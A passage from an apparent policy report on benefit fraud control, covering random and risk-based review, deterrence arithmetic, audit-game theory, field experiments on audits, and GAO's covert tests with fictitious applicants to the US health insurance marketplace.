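DWP assumes that short claims have the same rate of fraud and error as longer ones, and expects the rate in new claims to be typically lower because staff have recently assessed them. That is plausible for people whose circumstances change later, but much less so for someone who invents a claimant, takes a payment or two and disappears. DWP found that doubling the error rate in new Universal Credit claims would add 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate, or about £240 million. It considers this too small to need an adjustment, which is true for the national total, but the sample is not suited to finding out whether organised groups are using short-lived claims.

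DWP is also confident that its reviewers catch most cyber-enabled fraud, because it would be "very difficult" for a fraudulent claimant to pass the interview and supply all the evidence. A claimant who doesn't exist may well miss the interview, but DWP would then record only a failure to provide evidence and wouldn't learn how the claim had been approved. A real person with altered bank statements is harder to catch. The loan reviewers described earlier missed most of the edited documents they saw, and DWP's methodology note doesn't include a measured catch rate for its own reviewers.

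### Using audit results to choose cases for review

Random audits also provide training data. Because auditors check claims that looked safe too, a model trained on the results does not have an earlier model's blind spot, though it will still learn the auditors' mistakes. Digital Government Hub's analysis used SNAP audit records from 2017 to 2023 this way to find out what predicts a payment error.

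*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, November 2026) used the same kind of records to simulate ways of checking SNAP cases before the state pays. In risk-based review, a model trained on audits from fiscal 2022 and 2023 ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and reviewers search chosen parts of the riskiest ones, such as earnings or housing costs. With AI flags, a language model would compare the documents in each file with what the caseworker entered and flag specific discrepancies. In the combined method, reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases that have none.

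In the simulation, 27 states and districts began at or above the 6% threshold. Risk-based review brought 25 of them below it, AI flags alone brought 19 below it, and the combined method brought 26 below it. In the 25 places where both risk-based review and the combined method succeeded, risk-based review cost a median of about seven times as much.

No AI system read any files to produce this result. Chohlas-Wood started with the errors that auditors had recorded and assumed that AI would flag 80% of those it could in principle detect, and that 80% of its flags would be right. The main assumptions about reviewers also favour the flags:

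| | Searching one part of a case | Checking one AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting an error that is there | 50% | 80% |

By these figures, a reviewer spends about eight minutes checking flags for each error corrected. Searching takes much longer because many searches find nothing. If one search in five covers a part of the file containing an error, each correction takes 100 minutes. A large advantage for AI flags follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the simulation mainly adds an estimate of its size across real caseloads.

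Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, and combined review stayed cheaper in most places. The ratio fell to 2.5 when searches succeeded 90% of the time and rose to 14 when each search took 20 minutes. Even if the risk model identified exactly which cases contained an error, risk-based review alone would cost three times as much as combined review, because reviewers would still have to find the error.

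The ten-minute search is the most doubtful assumption. In a case study the paper cites, experienced caseworkers checked both earned and other income in under five minutes per case. The simulation allows 20 minutes for those two parts. At five minutes per part, the ratio drops to 3.5, and it would presumably drop further at the case study's speed, unless such quick checks miss more. The costs also leave out building the AI system and connecting it to state computers.

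For fraud, the more serious limit is that AI flags cannot find information that is missing from the file. If an applicant never mentions a job, there is no payslip to compare with the caseworker's entry. The simulation therefore assumes that AI cannot detect unreported or deliberately withheld information. This is why flags alone reduced errors only modestly in Massachusetts and left the state's error rate above 6%, although they worked quickly in California. When Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI could also detect such omissions, which would require information from outside the submitted documents, flags alone succeeded in all 27 places.

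The public audit records also exclude households found to be wholly ineligible, which would include invented ones, so the simulation does not cover invented households. The combined method also does not search flagged cases for problems beyond the flag, so a reviewer might correct a mistyped rent and miss a hidden job. An alternative that allowed searches in flagged cases brought all 27 places below the threshold but usually cost more. A state worried about fraud might find the extra cost worthwhile.

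Human reviewers may be worse at correcting omissions than the simulation assumes. In the simulation, a ten-minute search has a 50% chance of correcting every error in that part of the case, including income the applicant never reported. SNAP's auditors find such income by interviewing the household again and gathering new evidence, which a reviewer who only rereads the file does not do.

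## Choosing cases for review at random

An agency can audit a random sample of the claims it has already paid. It can also use randomised review, in which it sends some new claims to human reviewers by chance before payment, so that no claimant can be sure of avoiding a check.

Anyone who learns a fixed rule for choosing cases can adjust a claim just enough to avoid review, as with the rent limit in the imaginary city. If the agency also gives every claim a 2% chance of review, an attacker who claims less than the limit is still less likely to be reviewed, but can no longer be sure of avoiding it.

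### How quickly people learn a pattern

Two field experiments on other kinds of lawbreaking show that enforcement is less effective when it is predictable. In one, *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2024), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan to different ways of checking for drunk drivers. Some stations always set up their checkpoint at the site their chief thought best, and others rotated it at random among the three best sites. The rotating checkpoints cut night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, while the fixed ones had no significant effect.

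The fixed checkpoints also caught fewer drunk drivers as the campaign went on, while the rotating ones caught about as many as before. Drivers had probably just learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints, but a police chief who counted only arrests might have thought those checkpoints were reducing drunk driving.

Chile bans the sale of hake every September, when the fish breed. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) varied how often inspectors visited fish markets and how predictable their visits were, then sent mystery shoppers to find out who was still selling hake. Predictable visits became less effective as vendors moved their sales to other days. Frequent visits also worked less well than infrequent ones, because vendors who saw more inspections learned faster how to evade them. Many took the hake off display but still sold it to customers who asked.

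An organised group that submits many false claims could learn from reviews in the same way. An agency should therefore vary which facts its reviewers verify, as well as which claims they see.

### When a false claim stops paying

Suppose a false claim gains the claimant *B* if the agency misses it and costs the claimant *F* if the agency catches it. *F* might include a fine, a lost benefit or the risk of prosecution. If *q* is the chance of review and *d* is the reviewers' catch rate, the chance of getting caught is *q* × *d*, and the claimant's expected gain is

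(1 − *qd*) × *B* − *qd* × *F*

The claim does not pay when this is zero or less, which means

*qd* ≥ *B* / (*B* + *F*)

With *B* = £2,000 and *F* = £6,000, the right-hand side is 25%. Reviewers who catch every false claim they check would have to check 25% of such claims to deter them, and reviewers who catch half would have to check 50%. Reviewers who catch fewer than a quarter could not deter such claims even by checking all of them. The loan reviewers described earlier questioned only 10.6% of the edited documents, so they would be well below that quarter.

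The condition also shows why deterrence fails against stolen identities. If investigators can trace the claim only to the victim, *F* is close to zero for the thief, and the agency would have to catch nearly every claim to deter the thief. Realistically, it can only prevent such claims, for instance with a stronger identity check, or detect them.

Random review can expose a repeated fraud even if it stops few of the claims. Suppose a group submits 200 false claims of the same design, each with a 5% chance of review, and reviewers catch half of those they see. They will stop only about five, but they have over a 99% chance of catching at least one. The agency can then search for the others. This works only if reviewers can recognise the design and someone looks for similar claims after they find one.

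### Inspection games and audit games

The deterrence condition treats the chance of review as fixed, but game theory can also model how an agency would choose it. In an inspection game, one player decides whether to inspect and the other whether to cheat. If the inspector always checks, nobody cheats and the checks seem a waste of money, but if the inspector then stops checking, cheating becomes profitable again.

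The game reaches equilibrium only when both players act partly at random. The inspector checks just often enough that cheating gains nothing on average, which is 25% of the time in the example with perfect reviewers. People cheat just often enough for the checks to cover their cost, which means 3% of claims are false if a review costs £60 and catching a false claim saves £2,000. In equilibrium, a heavier penalty reduces how often the inspector checks but not how often people cheat.

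An agency can do better by announcing a review rate slightly above 25% in advance and keeping to it, because cheating then no longer pays. It becomes harder to keep this commitment once false claims are rare and a finance director asks why the agency spends so much on reviews that find nothing.

In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) study this kind of commitment with several targets to audit. The defender has one auditor and sets both the probability of auditing each target and the punishment for anyone caught. The attacker knows these choices and picks the target with the best expected payoff. The scheme therefore has to work even if everyone knows the probabilities, and only the result of each draw has to stay secret.

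Suppose a reviewer can check only one of two claims each day, one for £3,000 and one for £1,000, and an attacker who is caught loses the payment and pays a £1,000 penalty. The reviewer does best by checking the larger claim on two days in three, chosen at random. An attacker then expects to gain £333 from a false claim of either size, so cheating is still profitable. If the penalty rises to £2,000, the reviewer does best by checking the larger claim on five days in eight, and the attacker expects to lose £125 on a false claim of either size.

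The model also treats punishment as a loss to the defender. Blocki and colleagues give the example of a hospital where heavy fines for looking at patients' records create a fearful workplace. A benefit agency that threatens heavy penalties may similarly scare eligible people out of applying. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each check only some of the targets. Many agencies are in this position, since an officer who is good at checking tenancies may not know how to read a self-employed person's accounts.

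Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, bring the theory closer to benefits. They use the example of Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit with an asset limit of $2,000. Their model takes account of what a person would have received for an honest claim. If an honest claim pays *u*, a false one pays *P*, and getting caught costs *L* in total, including the lost payment, the agency needs a review rate of at least

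(*P* − *u*) / *L*

As before, with *P* = £2,000 and *L* = £8,000, the agency has to review 25% of claims to deter someone entitled to nothing. Someone already entitled to £1,500 has only £500 to gain, so reviewing 6.25% of claims is enough to deter them.

Because reviews cost money, the best policy in this model may let some people lie. It may also leave claims for the smallest payments unreviewed, since anyone willing to lie would ask for more. Exempting small claims would be risky in practice. The model assumes that a review always exposes a false report and that the agency can collect the penalty. An attacker who expects larger claims to attract attention might submit many small ones instead, particularly with stolen identities, so even small claims should have some chance of review.

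### Tax audits that also measure evasion

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) separates random audits from those that aim to recover money. Each year it examines roughly 15,000 randomly selected tax returns almost line by line to estimate how much tax people fail to report. It chooses most of the other returns it audits because they look likely to produce a large correction. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could both estimate unreported tax and recover money.

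Adaptive Bin Sampling starts with a model that predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find. It groups the returns by predicted amount, gives groups with higher predicted amounts a higher chance of selection, and picks returns at random within the chosen groups. Since the IRS would know each return's chance of selection, it could weight the results to estimate evasion among all taxpayers. An agency that audits risky claims more heavily weights its results in the same way.

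Henderson and colleagues tested this on randomly audited returns from 2006 to 2014. Each simulated year, the method could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it received the results a year later. The table compares two versions of the method with simpler ways of choosing.

| How the simulation chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Average error in the evasion estimate | Spread of the estimates | Audits that found under $200 |
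|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more precision | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adding chance sacrificed little revenue. The differences between the first three rows are within the margin of uncertainty, and both versions of Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much unpaid tax as purely random selection. Their estimates were right on average but imprecise. With a spread of 24.5%, a single year's estimate could easily be a quarter too high or too low, so an agency that has to publish an accurate error rate may still want a separate random sample.

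The method can also guarantee every risk group a minimum chance of selection, as randomised review requires. But the simulation used old tax returns, so taxpayers could not react to the new way of choosing audits, and the simulation couldn't measure whether the method would deter anyone.

### Audits that changed behaviour

Field experiments can measure deterrence, though the best-known ones concern taxpayers and local officials. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

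The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks and others reported to the government, but substantial evasion on income that people reported themselves. Past audits and letters both increased self-reported income but had no effect on income that others reported. For a benefit agency, this suggests concentrating random checks on facts that no independent source reports, such as self-employed earnings, instead of wages it can already see.

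*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Randomly chosen villages learned before construction began that government auditors would certainly examine their project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%. Engineers later dug samples from the roads and surveyed local prices and wages to estimate what each road had actually cost.

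The threat of an audit reduced missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. This is a large effect, but nearly a fifth of the money was still missing even when an audit was certain. Olken found that auditors mostly reported procedural faults and rarely found proof that could support a prosecution. In the deterrence condition, *q* was 100%, but *d* and *F* were still too low. Officials also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some replaced one kind of corruption with another.

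Brazil began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery in 2003. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities on their first audit with municipalities that had been audited before. Corruption was about 8% lower in the second group. It was also 7.5% lower for each additional neighbouring municipality audited, but only in places with local media, where the mayor was more likely to hear about those audits. Avis and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to mayors' fear of legal consequences, and estimate that a past audit made legal action 20% more likely.

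A second Brazilian experiment came closer to testing the effect of *q* alone. In May 2009, the federal audit agency chose 120 municipalities at random, announced that it would audit 30 of them a year later, and wrote to their mayors. This raised each municipality's yearly risk of an audit from about 5% to 25%. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, found that the share of purchasing processes with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points. They could not rule out that officials had moved their corruption to other funds or postponed it.

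The higher audit risk had no detectable effect on the quality of health services or on compliance with the rules of Bolsa Família, Brazil's cash benefit for poor families. Zamboni and Litschig suggest that health services showed no effect because auditors could not prove that staff had been absent, even though patients complained about closed clinics, and because the worst likely penalty was losing a job. They suggest that families on Bolsa Família mostly followed the rules already, probably because programme managers and neighbours could see roughly what a household earned and how many children it had.

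The Bolsa Família result is the most relevant to benefits and the least encouraging for randomised review. Zamboni and Litschig conclude that sending auditors to inspect households was not very useful because it produced little new information. The same is probably true wherever the community or another agency can easily observe the relevant facts. It is less likely to be true of an online claim in the name of an invented tenant, because neighbours have had no contact with the supposed claimant.

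None of these experiments tested organised groups that use stolen identities. The authorities knew who the mayors and Danish taxpayers were and where to find them. The evidence therefore supports randomised review mainly as a deterrent for people and companies the agency can find again, such as landlords, care providers and claimants who use their real names.

### How much capacity to reserve

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims and can review 5,000. It selects 4,000 by risk score and the other 1,000 at random from the remaining 96,000. A claim with a low score then has about a 1% chance of review. If reviewers catch 70% of the false claims they see, deterring a false £2,000 claim would take a penalty of roughly £270,000.

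Reviewing a small random share of cases will therefore not deter a well-informed cheat. It is mainly useful for finding kinds of fraud that the risk model misses. An agency that wants deterrence can concentrate its random reviews where people have a strong reason to cheat. For example, if 2,000 claims have rents just below the level that triggers a review, reviewing 500 of them at random would give each claim a 25% chance of being checked.

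When an agency reserves some reviews for randomly chosen cases, it misses fraud that targeted reviews would have caught. Suppose 10% of the claims selected by risk score are false, compared with 1% of the rest, and reviewers catch 70% of the false claims they see. If the agency moves 1,000 reviews from the first group to the second, those reviews stop about 7 false claims instead of 70. The real loss is probably smaller, because the agency would drop the least suspicious of its targeted cases first.

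No single share of random reviews is right for every agency. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, 2017), an early summary of the Rajasthan study, estimates that half the checkpoints should be on roads with less drunk driving. The 2024 version estimates that if drivers already had accurate beliefs about the campaign, the police should run a short one with 90% of checkpoints on the drivers' preferred road. An agency could begin by using 10% to 20% of its review capacity for random reviews, and increase the share if they keep finding types of false claim that the risk model rarely selects.

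### Weighting by the amount at stake

If the penalty stays the same, larger claims need a higher chance of review. The table applies the deterrence condition with *F* = £6,000.

| Gain from a false claim | Review rate needed, perfect reviewers | Review rate needed, reviewers who catch half |
|---|---|---|
| £500 | 8% | 15% |
| £2,000 | 25% | 50% |
| £6,000 | 50% | 100% |
| £10,000 | 63% | Not possible |

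If the penalty rises in proportion to the claim, the required review rate is the same for every amount. For example, it is 25% when the penalty is three times the gain. But this only works if the agency can collect the penalty, and many benefit claimants have little money.

The chance of review should rise gradually with the amount claimed. If it jumps from 5% to 50% at £2,000, the agency has created another limit for people to stay below. The agency should also add up claims that share a landlord, broker or bank account, and base the chance of review on the total. Otherwise a group can split one large fraud into many small claims, each with a low chance of review.

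### A draw that is secret and provable

Claimants and staff should not be able to predict the draw, but the agency must be able to prove later that it was fair. Brazil solves the second problem by drawing municipalities in public with the machines of a popular national lottery and broadcasting the results. A benefit agency can't publish its claimants' names, but it can borrow the idea:

1. Close the list of claims and record each one's chance of selection.
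2. Generate a secret number, and give an outside auditor a digital fingerprint of the list and the number. The fingerprint doesn't reveal them but would expose any later change.
3. Wait for a public number that nobody could know in advance, such as the next national lottery result, and combine it with the secret number.
4. Use the combined number to select the claims by a method fixed beforehand.
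5. Later, give the auditor the list and the secret number to repeat the draw and check that every selected claim reached a reviewer.

Outsiders can't predict which claims the agency will choose because they don't know the secret number, and the lottery result prevents staff from trying different secret numbers until they find one that leaves out a friend's claim.

A case selected for review should stay selected even if the claimant withdraws the claim. Otherwise someone who is asked for documents can drop the claim and apply again, hoping not to be selected. The agency should also mix random cases with targeted ones, as DWP does with its control cases, because reviewers who know a case was chosen at random may expect it to be honest and look less closely.

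An agency can keep the draw secret and still announce that it reviews cases at random, since people cannot be deterred by a risk they have never heard of. However, if it reviews only 1% of claims, publishing the exact rate may deter less than the agency hopes. When Avis and colleagues simulated telling every Brazilian municipality about its neighbours' audits, corruption changed little, because some mayors learned that they had overestimated the risk.

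### Limiting the burden on honest claimants

Most people selected at random will have done nothing wrong. If an agency randomly reviews 25,000 of 100,000 claims and 1% of all claims are false, about 24,750 of the reviewed claims will be honest. With a false alarm rate of 5%, reviewers would wrongly stop about 1,240 of them. Henderson and colleagues note that taxpayers can see an audit that changes nothing as unfair, and cite research suggesting that it can harm later compliance.

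The agency can reduce this burden by checking official records first and asking claimants only for what those records don't confirm. If it could recover the money later, it can also keep paying benefits while it checks, so that random selection alone doesn't leave someone unable to pay rent.

People who have just passed a review will reasonably want to be left alone for a while. The agency can make them less likely to be selected again but should not promise them a year without checks, because a dishonest claimant could pass one review with true information and then change the claim.

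## Testing the process with planted applications

Audits and random reviews can find only the false claims that people submit. An agency that wants to know whether a particular kind of false claim would succeed can submit one itself. In a covert test, authorised testers send a fictitious application through the live process from start to finish. Because they know the application is false, they can identify a false approval without investigating anyone. Covert tests are a form of red-teaming, in which authorised testers act as a system's attackers would.

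### Testing more than the model

A data team can test a scoring model by altering records and seeing how the score changes. The team can try thousands of records in an hour, but it learns nothing about what happens before or after scoring.

After hurricanes Katrina and Rita, GAO investigators applied for disaster assistance with false identities and invented addresses. Software at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) stopped their internet applications, so they registered by telephone, and FEMA sent cheques for people who did not exist. GAO later returned the cheques, according to the International Public Sector Fraud Forum's *A Guide to Pressure Testing*. A test of the website alone would have missed the weakness in telephone registration.

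A covert test also shows how people handle a doubtful case. The US Defense Department passes surplus equipment to police forces and other law enforcement agencies. GAO investigators invented a federal agency, gave it a website and applied. Officials emailed follow-up questions, and the investigators made up answers, including a statute that did not exist. They obtained over 100 controlled items worth about $1.2 million, such as night-vision goggles. The officials were right to ask questions, but they could have checked the answers by looking up the statute themselves.

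Covert tests are slow and use staff time, since each application may take weeks to process. GAO's tests often involve 20 applications or fewer, which is enough to find a route through the process but usually too few to measure how often that route works. An agency that only wants to measure its reviewers' catch rate can use seeded cases instead, which cost less because they go straight into the review queue.

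### Authority and choice of controls

The Forum's *Fraud Control Testing Framework* sets out a fuller method. Before testing, an agency should include the tests in its counter-fraud policy, have a board or committee oversee them, work out which laws apply, and name a senior official to approve each plan. Covert tests need extra approvals because testers make false statements and may use forged documents, which would normally be illegal. GAO's investigators write a plan covering the objectives, legal issues and controls they will test, and coordinate with authorities such as the Justice Department.

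An approved plan also protects the agency against fraud by its own staff. An employee caught submitting a false claim could say it was a test, and a plan dated before the claim would show whether that was true.

Testers may come across real fraud. The Forum advises them to consult investigators when this happens and to stop the test if necessary, because it could compromise an investigation.

An agency can't test every control, so it has to choose which ones to test. A Targeted Control Assessment examines one control or a few closely related ones. For example, an official might notice that the credit card system lets people approve their own spending, and a small test could confirm it. A Control Environment Assessment examines the most important controls across a whole scheme. An agency looking for oversight gaps will usually need a Control Environment Assessment, because these gaps depend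 on both the software and the reviewers. It can start with the top-ranked gaps in its threat model, then add concerns from staff and lessons from past investigations. The Forum suggests starting small and revising the list of planned tests every 12 to 24 months.

### Desk review or covert test

The Australian government's *How to start pressure testing guide* (2020) groups the available methods as research, observation, analysis and active testing. A desk review, in which testers read procedures and compare them with good practice, is a form of research. It is cheap and often sufficient. For example, if no procedure requires anyone to check who owns a property, a city can discover this by reading its procedures, without submitting an application for an invented tenant.

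Desk reviews fail when staff don't follow the procedure. Since October 2024, a broker who applies to the American health insurance marketplace for someone without a verifiable Social Security number or immigration document has been supposed to hold a three-way call with the customer and the call centre. In GAO's tests, the call centre let the two brokers finish without the customer. A desk review could easily have recorded the three-way call as a working control.

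The Forum also gives an example where a covert test would be a poor choice. Suppose an agency wants to know how well its staff check callers' identities. A tester might talk one employee into skipping the check, but the agency would learn little about its other employees unless the tester called a representative sample of them. The agency would do better to listen to recorded calls and find out how much of the information it asks callers for is publicly available.

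Covert tests are also limited because they usually end at the first control that works. If an identity check stops every planted application, the testers learn nothing about the reviewers behind it. The team can examine those later controls in a copy of the system, with help from the people who run it. The Forum also offers a planner for exercises in which staff split into attackers and defenders and talk through a process. These exercises are a cheap way to find ideas for live tests.

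### Protecting claimants and staff

Head Start is an American programme that funds child care centres for low-income families. GAO used fictitious applications to test whether centres checked parents' incomes. Investigators chose centres with many vacancies, and phoned ahead to confirm them, so that a fictitious child would not take a real child's place.

In 5 of the 15 tests, the investigators found fraud by the centres themselves, such as staff doctoring or deliberately ignoring income documents to make a family look eligible. In another 3, they found weaknesses, such as admitting a child without any proof of income. In the other 7 tests, the centres followed the rules.

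The Forum regards these tests as checks on controls, not on individual employees, though it accepts that misconduct may need a response. An agency should decide before the test how it will respond to a failed control and how it will respond to misconduct. A reviewer who followed the procedure and approved a planted application has exposed a fault in the procedure. If managers punish that reviewer, colleagues may protect themselves by rejecting more applications from honest people.

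Under GAO's rules, if someone uncovers a test, the investigators identify themselves immediately and tell the relevant law enforcement authorities. They stop the test if they discover a serious and immediate threat to public safety. They never publish recordings that criminals could use as a guide, and they usually keep the names of their invented people and companies secret.

A benefit agency should also confirm that its invented identities do not match real people, and arrange to recover any payments made on the planted applications. As with seeded cases, it has to keep them out of its statistics and training data.

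### Recording, repairing and testing again

The testers should record what happened at every stage, because the final decision alone does not show what to repair. Suppose the imaginary city plants 20 applications for invented tenancies and pays 16 of them. From its records, the city learns that routing sent 8 to officers, who stopped 4. The officers' catch rate was 50%, but even if they had stopped all 8, the city would still have paid the other 12, so it should repair routing first.

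The Forum rates each control as effective, partially effective or ineffective, using a standard that depends on the control. Fraud training can be effective even if a few employees have missed it, while some other controls are ineffective if they fail once in 10,000 times. A set of controls may also stop one person acting alone but fail against two who cooperate.

The Forum suggests asking "why" five times to find the cause of a failure. In its example, nobody verifies a piece of information because the system does not require it. The designers left that requirement out of the scheme because they did not understand the fraud risks. Adding the missing check repairs this scheme, but the same designers may leave a similar gap in the next one.

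Whether a repair is worth its cost can depend on whose losses the agency counts. In an example from the Forum, staff training and regular tests cost $250,000 over five years and reduce identity theft. The agency saves only about $164,000, but victims save another $277,000 in money and time, so the benefits exceed the cost only when the victims' savings are included.

After the repair, the agency should submit the same kind of application again, along with variations, because an attacker whose method stops working will probably try a similar one.

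### GAO's fictitious applicants

GAO's test of the federal health insurance marketplace is the fullest recent public example of this method in a benefit programme. Republican lawmakers requested it, according to Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025). GAO created 20 fictitious people and told its investigators to act as ordinary customers would, such as by phoning when the website told them to.

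GAO submitted the first four applications in October 2024, outside the usual enrolment season. At the time, people could apply out of season by stating that their income was below 150% of the federal poverty level, without proving it first. Two applications went through HealthCare.gov, the marketplace's website, and two through brokers. GAO found one broker on an official list and the other through an advertisement that appeared to promise monthly cash.

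All four applicants received fully subsidised cover for November and December, which cost the government about $2,350 a month. The table shows how each application moved through the checks.

| Application | Identity check | Proof the marketplace requested | What GAO sent in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website, first | Failed at first, then passed with fictitious documents | Income and citizenship | Nothing |
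| Website, second | Failed at first, then passed with fictitious documents | None | Nothing |
| Broker from official list | No identity documents requested | Social Security number, income and citizenship | A fictitious citizenship document, which the marketplace accepted |
| Broker from advertisement | No identity documents requested | Social Security number, income and citizenship | Nothing, but a notice said the marketplace had verified income from documents |

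Automated checks flagged every application at some point. The website's first identity check uses questions based on credit history, so it stopped both invented applicants, who had none. The brokers' systems flagged both Social Security numbers. Most of the failures came afterwards, when the marketplace had to resolve the flagged problems. It accepted fictitious documents, let brokers finish applications by telephone, and paid for cover while its requests for proof went unanswered.

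The mistaken notice about income may be the most worrying result. Someone could still act on an unanswered request, but once the marketplace had recorded the income as verified, nobody had a reason to look again. GAO did not report whether a person or software accepted the fictitious documents, so the test does not show which forgeries deceived a reviewer and which ones nobody examined closely.

GAO applied for 2025 cover for all 20 people, including the first four. The marketplace initially approved 19, and GAO abandoned the twentieth application when the broker stopped responding. The marketplace later cancelled one person's cover because GAO had not sent proof of citizenship, so it does sometimes enforce its requests. The other 18 still had cover in September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month.

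GAO got similar results when it tested the marketplace for 2014 to 2016. In September 2016, it reported that nearly all its fictitious applicants had kept their coverage after GAO submitted fictitious documents or none. Axios notes that those tests came before Congress raised the subsidies during the pandemic, so the higher subsidies did not create the weakness, though they may have made it more attractive to exploit. From 2021 to 2025, people just above the poverty level could get a standard plan with no premium. A broker who invented such a customer to earn a commission would not have had to pay anything to keep the policy active.

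CMS gave GAO technical comments and said it was taking steps to address the weaknesses. In August 2025 it closed the low-income enrolment route that GAO had used. CMS considered adding more controls before enrolment for 2026 but decided against it because it was unsure which other changes would take effect that year. In July 2026, its parent department accepted two GAO recommendations, to strengthen checks on customers' consent and to review periodically whether the new controls work.

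GAO promised more detail on the 2025 applications in a later report. In July 2026 it still described the investigation as ongoing, and no final report appears to be public.

### What four approvals out of four prove

A single approval proves that an application of that kind can get through. Four approvals out of four are evidence that the first was not a fluke, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the testers chose the cases.

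Suppose the four had been random draws from one kind of false application, and let *p* be the marketplace's approval rate for that kind. The chance of four approvals in a row is *p*⁴. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 47%, because

0.05<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 0.47

With 95% confidence, the approval rate would therefore be above about 47%. On the same assumption, 19 approvals out of 20 would put the rate above about 78%. If the marketplace stopped 90% of such applications, four approvals in a row would happen on average only once in 10,000 tries.

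GAO designed its cases to test particular controls rather than drawing them at random. It submitted them by different routes and entered the same four people in both years. The percentages show how much four or 20 cases could establish if they had been drawn at random, and they are not estimates for the marketplace. GAO describes the results as illustrative and says they cannot be generalised to everyone enrolled.

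### Using AI to write test applications

Writing convincing test cases takes time, but language models could produce many variations of an application letter or a set of documents. There appears to be no public account of a benefit agency using AI this way in a covert test. The closest recent work is the loan experiment by Ren and colleagues, which used AI-edited documents. It took place outside any real lender's process, so it tested only how reviewers read the documents. The simulated attackers in *FraudBench* also generate altered records automatically, but they test only the scoring model.

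The loan experiment also shows why someone should check AI-written cases before using them. An agency that planted files with the same accidental mismatches might conclude that its reviewers were good at catching forgeries, when they had caught only careless ones. AI may also produce 50 versions of the same trick, and the agency would learn less from those than from five different tricks.

### Ways a test can mislead

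The approval rate in a covert test measures how often false applications succeed, but people often mistake it for a fraud rate. *Big surprise, the ACA expansions are still rife with fraud*, from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, cites GAO's 23 approvals from 24 submissions as clear evidence of fraud, but GAO wrote all 24 applications itself. If 95% of false applications succeed, a covert test would give the same result in a programme that approves 950 out of 1,000 false applications as in one that approves 950,000 out of a million.

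Seto Bagdoyan, one of the GAO directors responsible for the work, said it focused on "indicators of potential fraud" and did not quantify fraud, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Obamacare enrollment fraud?*. Cirrone and Mizell report CMS's claim that 35% of marketplace enrolments may be illegitimate. GAO's tests with fictitious applicants can neither support nor refute that figure. CMS would need to examine a random sample of real enrolments to estimate the share that is illegitimate.

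Staff who expect a test may work more carefully than usual, so covert testers often keep it secret from the team. The Forum also wants testers to build trust with that team and design repairs together. An agency can keep tests covert and still work openly with staff by telling them that such tests take place, withholding the dates and cases, and discussing the results with them afterwards. The official who approves the plan should not manage the team under test. If a reviewer recognises one planted application, the testers should treat later results with caution, because colleagues may be looking for more.

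Testers may try only the tricks they already know. If the agency refuses all 20 planted applications, it has learned only that those 20 failed. Even if they were a random sample of one kind of false application, the approval rate for that kind could be as high as 14%. Testers who must follow a fixed script may also miss what an attacker would try next. GAO found the weakness at FEMA because its investigators turned to the telephone when the website stopped them. The test plan can allow such changes within limits that the approving official sets.

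An agency can also accept a finding and then fail to fix the problem. In 2016, GAO recommended that CMS find a way to resolve Social Security numbers it could not verify. By January 2019, CMS had built software to validate the numbers and save them to applications, and had begun requiring applicants to enter a number or declare that they had none. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. In late 2024, the marketplace approved two of GAO's planted applicants with Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. An agency should keep a finding open until a new planted application is stopped.

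## Acting on a discovered gap without harming honest claimants

An agency that learns how false claims get through will want to stop them quickly. Most ways of doing that also delay or deny some honest claims, and a badly designed response can do more harm than the fraud.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a programme receives a million claims, of which 5,000 are false. The agency adds a check that catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The check will flag 4,500 false claims and 49,750 honest ones, so only about 8% of its flags will be right.

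The share of claims that are false, here 0.5%, is the base rate. If *p* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

*cp* / [*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Check | False claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4,500 | 49,750 | 8% |
| Catches every false claim | 5,000 | 49,750 | 9% |
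| Wrongly flags 0.5% of honest claims instead of 5% | 4,500 | 4,975 | 47% |
| Followed by a second record that clears 80% of the honest flags and 10% of the false ones | 4,050 | 9,950 | 29% |
| Covers only 50,000 claims, of which 2,500 are false | 2,250 | 2,375 | 49% |

Most flags come from honest claims, so catching every false claim hardly helps. Reducing false alarms helps much more, and so does limiting the check to a group where fraud is common, although half the false claims in the last row go unchecked.

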